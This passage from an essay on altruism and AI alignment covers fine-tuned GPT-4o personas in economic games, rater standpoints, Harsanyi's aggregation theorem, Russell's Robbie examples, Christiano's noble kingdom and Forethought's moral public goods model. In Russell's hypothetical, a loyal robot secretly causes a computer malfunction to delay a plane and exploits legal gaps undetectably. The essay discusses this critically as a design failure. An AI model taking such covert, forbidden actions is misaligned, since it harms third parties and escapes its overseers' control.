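| Accept an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The training had a large effect in the game it used. The self-interested version completely stopped returning cooperation, but when moving first, it cooperated even when its own stated expectations made defecting more profitable. Lu and colleagues suspect that cooperation was the best first move in too many of its training examples.

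In the other two games, neither version behaved as its formula requires. A selfish player never returns money in the trust game, but the self-interested version did so more than half the time. It also refused the most unequal offer every time, though accepting would have earned it 15 points rather than 10. Lu and colleagues say that a Kantian would propose unequal splits and accept any offer, yet the Kantian version always proposed equal splits and refused half of the unequal ones. When they fitted a utility function to its choices, κ had risen from 0.05 to 0.41, close to the target, but its dislike of being ahead, which should have been zero, had fallen only from 0.61 to 0.44.

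They then asked both versions about driverless cars. In one dilemma, the respondent is riding with a family member or a coworker when the car must either kill its passengers or hit 20 pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives was about 27 with a family member in the car, compared with 46 for a car that always protects its passengers. For the car that saves the most lives, the Kantian version's answers were 66 with a family member and 67 with a coworker, while the self-interested version's were 20 and 88.

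Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the self-interested version responds to its personal stakes. But it would die in either case, so a real egoist should want the protective car whoever was in the next seat. This version gave that car 0 with a family member and 1 with a coworker. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o's earlier safety training may explain some of this.

The versions also set prices for two competing firms. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that maximised the firms' joint profit was 1.93. With instructions that stressed long-run profit, GPT-4o charged 1.84, the self-interested version 1.73 and the Kantian version 1.64. With instructions that encouraged competition, the Kantian version charged 1.44. That price doesn't fit the Kantian formula, even though it looks virtuous. A seller who considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has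 a reason to charge more than 1.47. The Kantian version may have learned to behave decently in general rather than to apply the formula.

After training, the Kantian version expected 85 percent of other players to cooperate first, up from 53 percent, even though every training example had assumed 33 percent. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a trust game where the model chooses how much of $10 to send to another player. When the models knew nothing about the other player's past behaviour, prosocial versions expected to get more money back than antisocial versions did. If this holds for assistants in general, making them kinder may also make them worse at predicting how kind other people will be.

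### What models advise

A model's advice depends on its predictions of how people behave and its standards for how they should behave. Suppose a user who cares only about money must propose either 50 points each or 85 for themselves and 15 for the other player, in a game where a refusal leaves both with 10. GPT-4o predicted that 36 percent of players would accept the unequal split. At that rate, proposing it would earn 37 points on average, so the user should propose the equal split. But 81 percent of people accepted the unequal split, so proposing it would have earned about 71. Advice based on GPT-4o's prediction would have left this user about 21 points worse off. The same advice might have suited a user who cared about the other player.

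Studies of actual advice are fewer and mostly older. In *GPT-3.5 altruistic advice is sensitive to reciprocal concerns*, Schmidt, Bonati and colleagues (2024) found that an early model's advice for dictator and ultimatum games took account of reciprocity but not of strategic risk. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of how models judge people's behaviour. They had 21 language models assess more than 40,000 fictitious decisions in social dilemmas, then used an evolutionary model to study how cooperation might develop among people who adopted the language models' standards.

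### What ratings express

Capraro and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made GPT-4 too optimistic about people. Lu and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness and harmlessness made GPT-4o put others first. Neither group compared a model before and after such training. Affonso cites a comparison on moral decisions in which training on ratings made models more biased. The models' preference for harm through inaction over harm through action reached 45 percentage points, compared with 5 in people. So training on ratings can move a model's judgments away from people's, though this result concerns action and inaction, not generosity.

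The information in a rating depends on which question the rater was answering. Suppose a user asks for help with a message to a flatmate who wants to share a repair bill. Response A is a clever excuse, worth 4 to the user and −6 to the flatmate. Response B proposes a fair split, worth 2 to the user and 0 to the flatmate.

A rater who considers only the user's own well-being prefers A. One who counts both people equally prefers B, because the totals are −2 for A and 2 for B. One who tries to judge by the user's overall utility compares 4 − 6λ for A with 2 for B, and prefers B only if they think the user's λ is above 1/3. A rater might also choose the response they would rather read. The reward model is trained only on which response won, so a vote for B could mean that the user cares about the flatmate or that the rater does.

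Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that raters may report what they expect from an AI, whereas people who write example answers for it to copy may pass on more of how people really behave.

Raters are also bystanders, who pay nothing when they favour a generous response. In James Konow's envelope experiment, bystanders divided money more equally than people with their own earnings at stake. If raters behave the same way, their ratings will make users look more generous than they are when they have to pay.

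The evidence on what raters express is thin. None of these studies asked people to rate the same responses from different standpoints, which would measure the difference directly. Researchers could show pairs like the two messages to three groups, asking the first which response they would want as the user, the second which is better for the user's well-being, and the third which is better for everyone affected. If the groups mostly agreed, it would matter little which question ordinary raters had in mind. If they often disagreed, developers would have to choose a question and put it in the instructions before treating the ratings as evidence of what users want.

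## Adding up people who love, envy or resent one another

Even a machine that knew exactly what each user wants would need a way to choose when users want different things. A machine designed to serve only its owner avoids this problem by ignoring everyone else. Any other machine has to combine people's preferences, and most proposals add them up. This is harder when people care about one another, because a gain for one of them also changes the others' utilities.

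### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The main argument for adding up people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he considered an agent acting on behalf of a group, and assumed that the agent and every member maximise expected utility. He also assumed that if every member is indifferent between two options, the agent is too. He proved that the agent must then maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

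A case with two people shows why. The outcome (2, 0) gives the first person a utility of 2 and the second a utility of 0. A coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each person an expected utility of 1, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (1, 1). The agent must be indifferent too. If it values (0, 0) at 0, (2, 0) at 6 and (0, 2) at 4, the toss is worth 5 to it, so (1, 1) must also be worth 5. It gets the same answer by counting each unit of the first person's utility as 3 and each unit of the second person's as 2.

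The theorem rules out some attractive alternatives. An agent that considered only the worse-off person would value (1, 1) at 1 and both (2, 0) and (0, 2) at 0, so it would prefer the certain outcome to the toss, although neither person does. Someone who cares about equality may object to Harsanyi's condition rather than to the agent's preference, since the toss is sure to leave one of the two with nothing.

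Alignment researchers still rely on the theorem. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite it to justify combining people's preferences as a weighted sum. They start from a separate utility function for each person, whereas developers usually pool everyone's ratings, and work out how to maximise the weighted total. Designers can also choose to limit the harm to any individual.

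Russell points out that the theorem also needs everyone to have the same beliefs about the future. In his example, a robot is looking after two children. One is sure it will rain and wants to see a film, and the other is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. The robot can please both by promising a film if it rains and the beach if it doesn't, because each child expects to get their choice. The robot then acts as if it multiplied each child's weight by the probability that child gave to the actual weather. If each is 90 percent confident and it rains, the child who predicted rain counts nine times as much as the other. Over time, people who made better forecasts would gain influence over a machine built this way.

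Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should give everyone equal weight. This doesn't settle whether the agent should add up people's overall utilities or only their own well-being, and the difference can be large.

### Why the kinder person gets less

Russell imagines that Robbie serves two people, Alice and Bob, by maximising the sum of their overall utilities. He gives only general formulas, but numbers make the consequences easier to see. Suppose Robbie has 100 units of something useful to share out, and each person's own well-being is the logarithm of what they get. Alice is selfish, while Bob has a λ of 0.5 for her. If Alice gets a and Bob gets b, their overall utilities are:

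Alice: ln a
Bob: ln b + 0.5 ln a

The sum is 1.5 ln a + ln b, which is largest when Alice gets one and a half times as much as Bob.

| What Robbie maximises | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of overall utilities | 60 | 40 |
| Sum of own well-being | 50 | 50 |
| Bob's overall utility alone | 33 | 67 |
| Alice's overall utility alone | 100 | 0 |

If Bob were dividing the units himself, he would give Alice 33. Robbie gives her 60, because he counts Bob's concern for her on top of her own wishes.

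Russell recognises that this may look grossly unfair, since Bob gets less than Alice merely because he is nicer. He answers that Bob would be content with the outcome and would even resist any transfer of resources from Alice to him, because it would make him less happy overall.

This does not follow from Russell's formulas. If Robbie moves one unit from Alice to Bob, Bob's well-being rises by about 1/40, or 0.025, and Alice's falls by about 1/60, or 0.017. Bob minds her loss half as much as she does, so his overall utility rises by about 0.017. He would welcome further transfers until he had 67 units. Only a transfer of more than about 47 units would leave him worse off overall than at the start.

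This holds generally because, at the split that maximises the sum, moving a tiny amount from one person to the other leaves the sum unchanged. If Alice is selfish, she loses by giving something to Bob, so his gain must equal her loss, however much he cares about her.

Russell suggests that anyone who finds Bob's contentment unrealistic should imagine that Alice is his newborn daughter. If Bob then has a λ of 3, Robbie gives the baby 80 units and Bob 20. Bob would choose 75 and 25, so even as a devoted father he would prefer five more units for himself.

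In a note, Russell mentions an alternative in which people care about each other's overall utility. This makes no difference when Alice is selfish, because her overall utility is then her own well-being. If Alice cares about Bob too, he can resist a small transfer, but only when the product of their two λs is greater than 1. That requires at least one of them to care more about the other than about themselves.

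A machine that tried to make Alice and Bob equally satisfied could give Bob even less. When Alice has 60 units and Bob has 40, his overall utility is about 5.7 and hers is 4.1. To equalise them, Robbie would have to give Alice about 90 units and Bob about 10. That result depends on where the scale starts, because the logarithm sets well-being at zero for someone with one unit. If zero were set at 100 units instead, both people's well-being would be negative. Bob's concern for Alice would then lower his overall utility, and he would get about 62 units. Russell notes that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used arguments like this against policies meant to ensure equal outcomes.

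Harsanyi's theorem does not settle which sum Robbie should use, because both are weighted sums of Alice's and Bob's overall utilities. If he gives Alice's overall utility half the weight of Bob's, the total is 0.5 ln a + (ln b + 0.5 ln a), which equals ln a + ln b and is maximised by the equal split. Choosing between the two sums therefore means choosing the weights.

### Counting a couple twice

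People who love each other gain from a sum of overall utilities at the expense of people who don't. Suppose Carla and Dev each put a weight of 0.5 on the other's overall utility. Write u for her own well-being and v for his. By the earlier formula for people who care about each other, their overall utilities are:

Carla: (u + 0.5v) / 0.75
Dev: (v + 0.5u) / 0.75

These add up to 2u + 2v. For two strangers who care only about themselves, the total is u + v, so Robbie counts the couple's well-being twice as much. If he shared 100 units among the four of them, with logarithmic well-being as before, Carla and Dev would get 33 each and the strangers 17 each. If a couple weighed each other at 0.9, Robbie would count their well-being ten times as much as the strangers'.

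If each person cares only about the other's own well-being, a weight of 0.5 makes the couple count 1.5 times as much as the strangers. This advantage is smaller but still looks unfair, since the strangers need the resources just as much.

Robbie could correct this by giving everyone one vote. With a λ of 0.5, Bob would then give two-thirds of his vote to his own well-being and one-third to Alice's. Carla and Dev would split their votes the same way, and together they would count as much as two strangers.

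But the correction makes things worse for Bob. Alice's well-being gets her whole vote and a third of his, while his own well-being gets the other two-thirds of his vote. Robbie now gives Alice 67 units and Bob 33. Under this rule, the couple no longer gain from caring, but anyone whose affection goes unreturned loses more because of it.

With larger groups, even very weak feelings add up. If 100,000 fans each have a λ of 0.001 for a singer, they add 100 to the singer's own weight of 1. Most people would be surprised if a hospital's scheduling software counted the singer's pain about a hundred times as much as theirs.

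### Should a machine count preferences about other people?

Dworkin objected to counting "external preferences", his term for preferences about what other people get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their wishes, each swimmer benefits from somebody else's preference as well as their own, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. The weight a swimmer's preference gets then depends partly on how much other people like swimmers.

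Ronald Dworkin was more worried about contempt than about admiration. In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Goodin quotes his view that individual rights protect citizens by prohibiting decisions that external preferences have probably produced. If a majority despises a minority, for example, a right can stop that contempt from becoming law.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that counting a neighbour's disinterested wish does not count anyone twice, and that leaving it out would treat the neighbour as less than an equal. This reply works well for voting, where everyone has one vote to use as they like, but less well for a sum of overall utilities, which gives Carla and Dev more weight than the strangers.

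A stronger reply is that ignoring external preferences can override what people want most. In the example of Bob and his newborn daughter, Robbie gives them 50 units each if he adds up only their own well-being. Bob would rather she had 75, and so would the baby if she could express a preference. To treat them equally, Robbie would be refusing a change that both of them want.

Sometimes external preferences are also almost the only ones a machine has. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their approach on people's choices about who should receive a donated kidney and how a charity should distribute food. Those choices are mostly about what happens to others, so a machine that deleted external preferences from the data would have almost nothing left to add up.

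Harsanyi nevertheless came to favour excluding all external preferences, though he accepted that altruism is real. *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) rejects the idea that people pursue only their own happiness. It defines a person's utility by their informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. A well-informed parent would still want their child to do well. Even so, Harsanyi wrote in a note that external preferences should certainly stay out of the "social utility function", the sum that guides decisions for everybody.

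The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in a reply to Harsanyi, also argues strongly that social decisions should ignore "non-affective" concern for others, whether kind or malicious. This is concern that makes people's preferences differ from what is best for their own welfare. If Bob feels happier when Alice does well, his happiness is part of his own welfare and still counts. Ng would ignore Bob's willingness to give up more for Alice than he gets back in happiness.

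Robbie can avoid much of this conflict by dividing the units according to each person's own well-being and then letting people give them away. He gives Bob and Bob's daughter 50 units each, and Bob passes 25 of his to her, which produces the split Bob wanted. In the original example, where Bob's λ is 0.5, he would pass on nothing, and both adults would keep 50. Love then affects only what people do with their own share, so kind people end up with fewer units only if they choose to give some away.

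But people can't pass some things on. If a patient at the front of a hospital queue wants a sicker patient to go first, the software running the queue has to register that wish and act on it. The arrangement also works poorly when many people care slightly about the same stranger. Each may care too little to give alone, even if all would be glad if everyone contributed.

### Envy, pride and malice

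Some people would use their share to make others worse off. Russell recounts a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who visited Bangladesh after a major flood. A farmer there had lost his house, fields, animals and one of his children. When Sachs said how sad he must be, the farmer replied that he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

Russell thinks that negative altruism comes less often from sadism than from envy and its opposite, which he calls pride. An envious person is unhappy about how far ahead someone else is, and a proud person enjoys being ahead. Write w for a person's own well-being, v for the other person's, and C, E and P for how strongly the person feels care, envy and pride. In a note, Russell offers this formula, which he admits is somewhat oversimplified:

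overall utility = w + C × v − E × (v − w) + P × (w − v)

Collecting the terms gives:

overall utility = (1 + E + P) × w + (C − E − P) × v

Like malice, envy and pride therefore reduce the weight on the other person's well-being, and they also increase the weight on one's own. The altruism weight that shows up in choices is the second bracket divided by the first, λ = (C − E − P) / (1 + E + P).

This means that two people with different feelings can behave identically. Here are two versions of Bob, both dealing with a selfish Alice:

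| | Bob with envy and pride | Bob without them |
|---|---|---|
| Care (C) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Envy (E) and pride (P) | 0.1 each | 0 |
| Overall utility | 1.2 × own + 0.3 × Alice's | 1 × own + 0.25 × Alice's |
| λ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| What Bob would keep out of 100 units | 80 | 80 |
| What Robbie gives Bob, judging by λ | 44 | 44 |
| What Robbie gives Bob after deleting envy and pride | 40 | 44 |

No choice between outcomes for Alice and Bob could reveal whether Bob cares about her a lot but also feels envy and pride, or cares a little and feels neither. Yet if Robbie adds up overall utilities and leaves out envy and pride, he has to treat these two Bobs differently. The Bob who cares more about Alice gets less, because envy and pride no longer offset his caring. Russell accepts that the two are hard to distinguish.

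The kind of benefit could also help to tell them apart. Russell notes that real envy usually concerns visible things such as status and possessions, rather than well-being itself. Suppose Alice would benefit equally from a new car and from a back pain treatment that nobody would notice. If Bob gladly contributes to the treatment but resents the car, he probably cares about her and envies her. If he is equally lukewarm about both, he probably just cares less about her.

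Envy of visible things can also leave everyone worse off. Alice sees Bob's new car but not the overtime that paid for it, so she works overtime to buy one too. If machines helped each of them get ahead of the other, both would work longer hours and end up level again. Russell says that machines will need to understand the importance of what the economist Fred Hirsch called "positional goods", which people value partly because others lack them.

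If Alice and Bob have the same C, E and P, their envy and pride cancel out when Robbie adds their overall utilities, leaving (1 + C) × (w + v). He would therefore divide things between them in the same way whether or not he counted those feelings.

Even mild envy adds up when many people envy one person. Suppose 1,000 villagers each have an E of 0.002 towards a rich neighbour, and no care or pride. Together they subtract 2 from the neighbour's own weight of 1, leaving −1. A machine acting on the total would then try to make the neighbour miserable, even if no villager's own life got any better. Each villager's envy is so mild that Robbie could easily overlook it in their everyday choices.

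### Leaving hostile preferences out

Cases like this led Harsanyi to exclude preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our reason for wanting to satisfy anyone's preferences is sympathy with other people, and sympathy can't oblige us to help one person hurt another. A sadist's other preferences, such as those for food, medicine or friendship, would still count as much as anyone else's.

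The argument is a reason for a machine to ignore a villager's envy, but not a father's love for his daughter. Harsanyi later excluded all external preferences, so his position needs separate support. The best available is Dworkin's objection about double counting.

Russell largely follows the earlier, narrower exclusion. He thinks it reasonable for designers to put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales of justice" when preferences are malicious. He is blunter in a set of slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*: "Zero out negative-altruism preferences (sadism, pride/envy)". In the book, he hesitates over pride and envy because they are so common that ignoring them could have large effects, and because they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in positive forms such as self-respect and admiration for others. He also reports that some psychologists think people's self-esteem depends on the standing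 of the groups they belong to. An AI that gave no weight to anyone's standing might miss much of what people want from their work or their football team.

Goodin calls removing such preferences "laundering" and compares it with relying on rights. Laundering is an input filter, applied before anyone adds the preferences up, while rights are output filters, which block certain decisions whatever the total.

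The two can lead to different decisions. Suppose most people on a street dislike one family, and a machine schedules the roadworks. A rule against harassment would stop it from cutting off the family's water. But if the dislike still counted, the machine would put the noisiest work outside their house whenever the rules allowed. Goodin also thinks that counting degrading wishes shows disrespect even when they are outweighed. The family might reasonably object to their neighbours' contempt being counted at all.

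Goodin wants to justify laundering without simply declaring some preferences bad, so he looks for reasons within people's own preferences. One is that people's choices do not always reflect what they want, because they may be ignorant or fail to picture the alternatives. A person might also agree to stop meddling in other people's lives if they stop meddling in his. Many people also have preferences about their preferences. Someone who envies a sister and hates the envy would be grateful to a machine that ignored it.

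These reasons cover much ordinary envy, but not the person who is happy to be spiteful. For that case, Goodin draws on Hegel to argue that a sadist gets more satisfaction from humiliating a person than from kicking a dog because people have a dignity that dogs lack. If public policy treated the victims like animals, the satisfaction would disappear. Goodin concludes that the sadist's own preferences imply a wish for policy to respect the victims' dignity.

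The argument is ingenious but doesn't go far enough. It shows at most that a sadist needs other people to respect the victim, not that he wants a machine to ignore his wish to humiliate the victim. It also has little to do with envy, since the farmer in Bangladesh could enjoy his neighbour's loss even if the law protected the neighbour's dignity. Goodin also cites Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy, which covers spite directly. But that appeal relies on a moral view about why preferences matter, which a spiteful person may not share.

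Goodin is more persuasive when he argues that people launder their own preferences. Anthropologists in Thai villages found that people often voted differently on public works from how they had said they would, and that the community's interests mattered more to them as the discussion went on. Studies of American elections found that voters responded to the state of the national economy rather than to changes in their own finances. Goodin's explanation is that a single vote almost never decides an election, so people gain very little by voting selfishly and instead vote for what they think is right.

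An AI could use this by asking people what would be best for everyone, as well as what they want for themselves. But Goodin admits that "principled malevolence" would remain, because some people sincerely believe that others deserve to suffer. Designers would still have to decide whether to count that belief.

### Would the exclusion delete complaints about unfairness?

Resentment is on Harsanyi's list, and people often resent being treated unfairly. Fehr and Charness report estimates from dictator experiments that show how much this could matter. On average, people had a λ of about 0.63 when they were ahead and −0.21 when they were behind. If envy explains the whole difference, and people feel no pride and care equally about others in both positions, then C is 0.63 and E is about 1.06 in Russell's formula.

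Now suppose a machine can raise Ben's pay from 10 to 20 while three colleagues who do the same work stay at 10. If pay is treated as well-being, each colleague's overall utility falls by about 4.3. Their total loss of about 13 is more than the 10 that Ben himself gains, so a machine that counted everything would refuse the raise. If it ignored the envy, it would count each colleague as 6.3 better off, because they care about Ben, and would approve the raise.

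Deleting the envy seems right if Ben won the money in a lottery, but wrong if he got it because he is the manager's nephew. His colleagues could make the same choices in both cases, so a machine that judged only by those choices would treat a justified complaint as spite.

The machine could look for other evidence, such as how a colleague reacts when offered the raise instead. An envious colleague would be delighted, while someone who believed in equal pay would feel uneasy about taking it. The machine could also ask people who have nothing to gain. In James Konow's envelope experiment, people who had not first divided their own earnings split money equally between two strangers, so their preference for equality can't have been envy. Finally, the machine could check whether the complaint fades when there is a good reason for the difference in pay, such as longer hours.

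Edge's *Antisocial Preferences*, a short essay about experiments in which people can destroy one another's money, similarly separates basic spite from paying to punish someone who has broken a social norm. An observer who saw only the punishment might confuse the two. Russell accepts that the desire for revenge helps to keep people in line, but thinks deterrence and prevention could do this equally well. A machine would then support a punishment if its benefit to society justified the harm to the offender, without counting anyone's pleasure in that harm.

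How much fairness counts depends on which preferences the designers exclude. If they exclude only hostile motives, a bystander's wish for equal pay still counts, but excluding every external preference, as Harsanyi later proposed, removes that wish along with the envy. The underpaid colleagues' need for money would then still count, but their objection to earning less than Ben for the same work would not.

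Harsanyi had another way to protect them. As a rule utilitarian, he judged actions by whether they followed the rules that would do the most good if people generally adopted them. A rule of equal pay for equal work could qualify, because it prevents favouritism and gives people a reason to trust their employer. If the machine followed that rule, it would not favour the manager's nephew, even if it gave no weight to anyone's resentment.

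This handles unfairness better than treating it as one more preference would. If the colleagues' claim depended on how much they resented Ben's raise, they would have a weaker claim if they were fond of him, and none at all if they had learned to expect nothing better. They would lose out for being good-natured, as Bob did when Robbie gave 60 units to Alice.

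## Serving one person or serving many

Russell calls a machine that serves only its owner a loyal AI, and he gives an example of how it could go wrong. Harriet has forgotten that her anniversary dinner is at seven, and she is due to meet the secretary-general at seven thirty. Her robot, Robbie, considers only her preferences and so arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane.

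A machine that cares equally about everyone has the opposite fault. In another of Russell's stories, Harriet comes home hungry, having missed lunch. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, so he is leaving and she will have to make her own dinner. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He points out that nobody would buy such a robot, so it would not help people in Somalia either.

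### Why neither robot does what Harriet wants

Most owners are partial altruists, and neither robot models what they want well. The first acts as if Harriet cared only about her own well-being, which amounts to a λ of 0 for everyone else. Russell notes that if she were scrupulous and altruistic, a robot that understood her preferences would never consider delaying the plane. The second robot acts as if her λ for every stranger were 1.

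An intermediate λ would not work either. Suppose delaying the plane is worth 10 to Harriet and does a total of 40 in harm to the secretary-general and her staff. Suppose also that having Robbie cook dinner is worth 1 to Harriet, while his help would be worth 1,000 to people in Somalia. With a λ of 0.1 for everybody, Robbie would delay the plane and then leave for Somalia.

Like the dictators who would neither take nor give, Harriet may think that harming strangers is wrong but helping them is optional, a view that no fixed weight can express.

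Harriet is a harder case if she cares about nobody, because then she does want the plane delayed. One proposal is strict liability, which would make her or the manufacturer liable for whatever Robbie does, as dog owners often are when their dogs bite. Russell thinks this would only lead Robbie to act undetectably. Even a robot that never broke the law would push into supermarket queues and walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. People seldom exploit every gap in the law, because they understand the moral principles behind it or because they aren't clever enough to find the gaps. A loyal robot would be clever enough to find them and would have no reason to care about the principles.

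Russell concludes that a loyal AI must also consider other people's preferences. An impartial AI needs some loyalty to its owner, perhaps depending on how much the owner paid.

### A kingdom of well-served nobles

Even if every assistant understood its owner perfectly, all the owners could end up with an outcome they like less than another available one. Christiano's example is a kingdom with a thousand nobles, who each have an income of 10,000, and a million peasants, who each have an income of 1, so the nobles receive about 90 percent of all income. Well-being rises with the logarithm of income. Each noble cares as much about all the peasants together as about themselves, so their λ for any one peasant is one millionth.

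A noble who gives away 1 unit of money loses 1/10,000 of a unit of well-being. Spread among the peasants, the money raises their total well-being by 1 unit, which the noble counts as 1/1,000,000 of a unit. The noble's loss is 100 times the value they place on the peasants' gain, so a good assistant would advise against the gift. But if all thousand nobles give 1 unit of money, the peasants gain 1,000 units of well-being. Each noble counts that as 1/1,000 of a unit, which is ten times their own loss.

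The table shows what happens if the kingdom taxes the nobles and shares the money equally among the peasants. A noble's overall utility is the logarithm of their own income plus the logarithm of a peasant's.

| Arrangement | Noble's income | Peasant's income | Noble's overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loyal assistant for each noble, no tax | 10,000 | 1 | 9.21 |
| 45 percent tax | 5,500 | 5.5 | 10.32 |
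| 90 percent tax | 1,000 | 10 | 9.21 |
| One impartial machine that equalises incomes | 11 | 11 | 4.79 |

Christiano writes that the nobles would prefer a 90 percent tax to none. IssaRice, in *Moral public goods example*, calculates that 90 percent is the highest rate a noble would accept, so at that rate they are no better off than with no tax. Nobles would most prefer a 45 percent rate. The impartial machine leaves them far worse off than any other arrangement, which is the Somalia problem on a national scale. Double counting has almost no effect here, because the nobles' concern adds only a thousandth to each peasant's weight.

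Everyone in the kingdom prefers the 45 percent tax to no tax, but no noble would pay it voluntarily. If the other 999 nobles pay, a noble who keeps the 4,500 they would have paid in tax gains about 0.6 units of well-being. Their concern for the peasants offsets less than 0.001 of that.

Christiano calls redistribution in such a kingdom a moral public good, something that many people want for moral reasons but none wants enough to pay for alone. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty, provided everyone else did. His son David argued that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, some kind person will do it without the government's help. The kingdom is a counterexample, since all the nobles want the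 peasants to have more but none gives anything.

The kingdom also shows how an assistant could misread its owner. When a noble refuses to give 1 to the peasants, the refusal shows only that the noble's λ for each peasant is below 1/10,000. The true figure is a hundred times smaller, yet the noble wants a large tax. An assistant that took the refusal as indifference might help the noble campaign against a tax the noble would vote for. It would do better to ask separately what the noble would give alone and what they would want everyone to give.

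The case for the tax depends on Christiano's numbers. If the nobles received 60 percent of all income, their preferred tax rate would be about 17 percent, and if they received half or less, they would want no tax. If each noble in the original kingdom also cared as much about the nobles as a group as about themselves, the preferred rate would fall from 45 to 27 percent. Christiano accepts that a noble who cares about nobody else loses money under the tax.

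The example also works with less extreme inequality. Suppose there are a billion rich people and a billion poor people, and a dollar does 100 times as much good for a poor person. Each rich person cares five times as much about themselves as about all the poor people together. If only one rich person gives a dollar, the good it does is worth one fifty-millionth as much to them as the dollar they gave up. If every rich person gives a dollar, the total good is worth 20 times as much to each of them as their own dollar.

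### Forethought's model

Forethought applies the argument to a much richer future, in which people decide what to do with distant galaxies. Each person can spend money on three things. Basics (x) include food and shelter. Private projects (y) are things that only this person values, such as simulations of themselves. The shared good (g) is something everyone values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. The utility function is:

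utility = √x + 0.025 × y + (5 × 10⁻¹²) × g

Here x and y are the person's own spending, and g is everyone's spending on the shared good. People care a good deal about their private projects and only a tiny bit about the shared good. The 10 billion people have $100 trillion in total.

| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with all the money | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
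| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with equal shares, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each of the 10 billion people has $10,000. A dollar spent on private projects is worth 0.025 to the person who spends it. Each extra dollar spent on basics is worth less than the last, and after $400 it is worth less than 0.025. So people acting separately spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. When they act together and each contributes a dollar, the shared good receives $10 billion, which is worth 0.05 to each person. That is more than a dollar of private projects is worth, and more than a dollar of basics is worth after the first $100. Everyone therefore spends $100 on basics and contributes $9,900.

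The agreement raises each person's utility from 260 to 505. But someone who broke it while everyone else kept to it would have 755.

Forethought concludes that how power is distributed, and whether people can coordinate, may matter more than how altruistic they are. The model supports this over a wide range of altruism levels. If everyone cared ten times as much about the shared good, people acting separately would still spend nothing on it, and people acting together would spend only 1 percent more.

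Below a certain level, though, altruism matters a great deal. If people cared less than half as much about the shared good as the model assumes, even perfect coordination would produce nothing, because each of them would value $10 billion for the shared good less than a dollar for their own projects. Coordination would also produce nothing if fewer than 5 billion people took part. Forethought thinks people will more likely value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as the shared good, rather than the model's 5 billion times. In that case, the deal could be worthwhile for much smaller groups.

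What people agree to fund also matters. They might all want to punish wrongdoers excessively, or they might coordinate with only some people. Forethought describes a nationalist who values a dollar spent on the nation at 0.01 and a dollar spent on the shared good at 0.0001. To this person, a deal with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much as a deal with all 10 billion people.

### When coordination doesn't help

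Forethought acknowledges that people today seem to behave quite differently from those in its model. People today tend to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is more effective than they thought. If each person in the model always gave 1 percent, the shared good would get $1 trillion whether or not they coordinated, and whether one person had all the money or everyone had an equal share.

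Forethought suggests that such a person may contain two "sub-agents", one caring about private goods and the other about shared goods, that bargain over the budget. They settle on a fixed split if the shared-goods side cares about how much this person contributes rather than about the total. What that side wants is then no longer really a public good, and its motive is close to warm glow.

The evidence on donations fits these fixed shares better than it fits the main model, since people seem willing to change where they give but not how much. Forethought replies that after superintelligent AI arrives, people will be so rich that they soon run out of uses for money that bring diminishing returns. How they use the rest will depend on any goals for which each extra dollar counts as much as the last. That may be right for people rich enough to own galaxies, but it is a weak basis for designing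 an assistant for people with ordinary wealth.

Sharing out power can also reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose each person values the first dollar they spend on themselves at 1, any further dollar on themselves at 0, and each dollar anyone spends on the shared good at 0.1. One person with $100 spends $1 on themselves and $99 on the shared good. Five people with $20 each contribute only $95, even if they coordinate, because each would lose 1 by giving up their first dollar and gain only 0.5 from the extra $5 for the shared good. With smoother diminishing returns, such as a square root, Forethought finds that people who coordinate contribute more than a dictator does, while people who can't coordinate contribute less.

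### Limits that users never state

Preventing an assistant from sabotaging planes is easier than arranging a tax, and developers have published rules about it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. It distinguishes between "principals", whose instructions Claude should follow and on whose behalf it acts, and others, such as third parties in a conversation, whose interests it should give weight to. Under this arrangement, Robbie would work for Harriet but would have to consider how the delay affected the secretary-general.

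Some of these limits apply whatever the principals want. If a business that uses Claude in its products and a user want different things, Anthropic tells Claude to side with the business in most cases, but not if this would significantly harm third parties. Claude should also refuse actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked, and should basically never lie to anyone it deals with. If the training works, even a Harriet who cares about nobody could not get Claude to tell the airport a false story about the plane. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

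Other limits come from the user, who hasn't mentioned them. Askell and Carlsmith call these "background desiderata" and give the example of a programmer who probably wants Claude to keep using the same programming language. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the company has since updated, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an AI agent is expected to fill in missing details while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". An altruistic Harriet who asked Robbie to rescue her evening would be making the same kind of request, because it wouldn't occur to her that she had to tell him to leave the plane alone.

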